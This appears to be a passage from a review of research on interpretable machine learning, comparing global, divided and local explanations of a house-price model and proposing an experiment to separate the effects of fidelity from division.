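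Wang and colleagues extended the idea of base weights with additions so that it also covered related tasks. Their experiment compared separate explanations of two tasks with labels showing how each weight changed from one task to the other. They didn't repeat the test on regions because Bo and colleagues had already done it.

For air pollution, people who saw the changes estimated the second explanation's figure more accurately than people who had separate explanations. For health risks, the type of explanation had no reliable overall effect on accuracy. Ratings of ease didn't differ reliably for either topic. In the preliminary interviews with 16 students, four preferred separate explanations because they seemed easier or more straightforward. The air pollution result gives some support to the idea that people learn divided explanations better when they can see how the parts relate. Bo and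 colleagues found that relating the parts made people faster, but not reliably more accurate.

Chan and colleagues also asked people to try their software for exploring groups of similar explanations. They concluded that it encouraged more inventive interpretations of a model. Such interpretations can be wrong, so this is stronger evidence that the software encourages exploration than that it improves understanding.

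### Fidelity or division

In the King County experiment, the divided explanations matched the forest better than the global formula did. People may therefore have gained from the higher fidelity that the division produced, rather than from the division itself.

One way to examine this is to work out how large people's errors would have been if they had simply copied the explanation's estimate while it was in view. Bo and colleagues give each explanation's average error for smaller and larger houses in the full dataset. Since half of the test houses were large, the expected error from copying is roughly the average of those two figures.

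| Explanation | Expected error from copying |
|---|---|
| Global formula | $81,000 |
| Two separate formulas | $60,000 |
| Base weights plus additions | $65,000 |
| Local formulas | $37,000 |

Copying would therefore have given people with the global formula an error $16,000 to $44,000 larger than the other groups'. The actual gap was $79,100, so fidelity doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, at least not through copying. People with the global formula would have done much better by copying it, whereas the other groups' average error of $66,000 was only a little above what copying would have given them.

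People with the global formula may have done so badly because they stopped trusting it and guessed, after the third page of every trial showed them how far it had missed. That would still be an effect of low fidelity. Another possible reason is that the 100 test houses were harder for the global formula than the average house in the data, in which case the expected figures above are too low.

The local formulas are stronger evidence that fidelity isn't enough. They matched the forest far better than either divided explanation, but people who saw them didn't reliably predict it better, even with the formula in view. When the formula was hidden, they did worse on large houses. They could carry over little from one house's formula to the next. For people to predict a model unaided, an explanation has to be both faithful and easy to learn. Dividing an explanation may therefore help by making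 it easier to learn, apart from any effect on fidelity.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the effect of changing only an explanation's accuracy. They showed 200 people line graphs of measurements over time and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. A highlighted stretch of the graph supposedly showed what the AI had used. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they knew which stretch mattered, and the highlighting overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

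After 20 practice trials with feedback, people predicted another 20 classifications without feedback. They did worse when the explanation had 70% or 55% overlap with the right stretch than when it had 100%. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A more accurate explanation can therefore improve understanding without being divided, but greater accuracy doesn't always help. Overlap doesn't measure fidelity, which compares outputs, so these percentages don't translate into errors in house prices.

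In Baer and colleagues' experiment, less accurate highlighting reduced the number of people who predicted the AI well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Similarly, a lower average house-price error among people with divided explanations could mean that some understood the forest much better and others no better. Baer and colleagues also found that some people who predicted the AI accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Someone could likewise predict house prices well without knowing that the weights change at 2,500 square feet.

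*Rules or Weights?* (2026) held fidelity at 90% for every explanation while comparing decision trees with linear formulas, and smaller versions of each with larger ones. Bo and colleagues' experiment did not hold fidelity constant. Neither it nor their fidelity tests included a single formula as long as the two separate ones combined. The experiment's results could therefore be due to division, fidelity, extra detail or some combination of these.

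### More regions, borderline cases and exceptions

Bo and colleagues tested only two regions. They expected further splits to give people more to learn, especially in a short online study. The studies of rules, where the decision set had 12 rules and MUSE allowed up to five regions, suggest that people can cope with more parts if they can look at them. But participants in those studies answered with the explanation in view, so the results don't show how many regions someone could remember.

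It is also unclear how well people choose which region's weights to use. When Bo and colleagues' participants could see the explanation, they didn't have to choose, because the screen showed the right weights for each house. When the explanation was hidden, they had to remember both the boundary and the weights for each side. The reported results compare small houses with large ones, but not houses close to the boundary with houses far from it. Someone who remembered only that "big houses" have different weights might do well with a house of 4,000 square feet and badly with one of 2,600.

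None of these experiments shows whether people overgeneralise within a region either. People have reason to be careful there, because even the separate formula for large houses was far from the forest's predictions on average, and people in the experiment made larger errors on large houses than on small ones. A divided explanation could make the formula's inaccuracy harder to notice. In the interviews, one student thought the two separate formulas were much more accurate than the global one because they took more into account. The student was right about their average accuracy, but someone with that impression might also trust the large-house formula when a house has unusual features.

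### An experiment to separate these possibilities

A better experiment would vary fidelity and division independently. Four groups could see explanations of the same invented system, each with eight weights:

| | Low fidelity | High fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One formula | Four useful features and four that barely matter | Four useful features and four terms for how they interact |
| Two regions | A boundary where the effects of features stay the same | A boundary where they change |

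In the low-fidelity column, both explanations would give nearly the same estimates, because splitting cases at a boundary where nothing changes would barely affect them. To make the high-fidelity explanations equally faithful, the experimenter could set the system's prediction halfway between their two estimates. If the single formula gives $580,000 and the two-region explanation gives $620,000, the system would predict $600,000, and each explanation would be off by $20,000. The two explanations would then be equally faithful in every case, not just on average.

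If fidelity accounts for the gain, both groups in the right-hand column should do better than those on the left, by similar amounts. If division itself helps, the groups with two regions should do better than those with one formula at the same level of fidelity. A fifth group with a four-weight formula would show the effect of length, and a sixth with no explanation would show whether any of the explanations made people do worse.

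The experimenter could then repeat the high-fidelity comparison with four and eight regions, both with the explanation in view and from memory. Participants would also see pairs of houses, one just below a boundary and one just above it, say which region each belongs to, and estimate the system's prediction for each. Asking for the region separately would show whether a wrong estimate came from choosing the wrong formula or from misapplying the right one.

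A measure that Wang and colleagues used for related tasks would show which formula an estimate follows:

log |estimate − wrong region's figure| − log |estimate − right region's figure|

Suppose the right region's formula gives $700,000 and the neighbouring one gives $600,000. An answer of $680,000 is $80,000 from the wrong figure and $20,000 from the right one, so it scores log 4, or about 1.4. An answer of $620,000 would score about −1.4. If people mix up regions mainly near the boundary, negative scores should cluster there.

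Finally, each region should include a few cases that the explanation gets badly wrong, such as very old houses among the large ones, and some questions that it can't answer. Participants should be able to answer "I don't know", as they could in the study of anchors. If people with two regions gave that answer to these questions less often than people with an equally faithful single formula, and their wrong answers tended towards the predictions of the region's formula, then dividing the explanation would have moved the overgeneralisation inside the regions instead of removing it.
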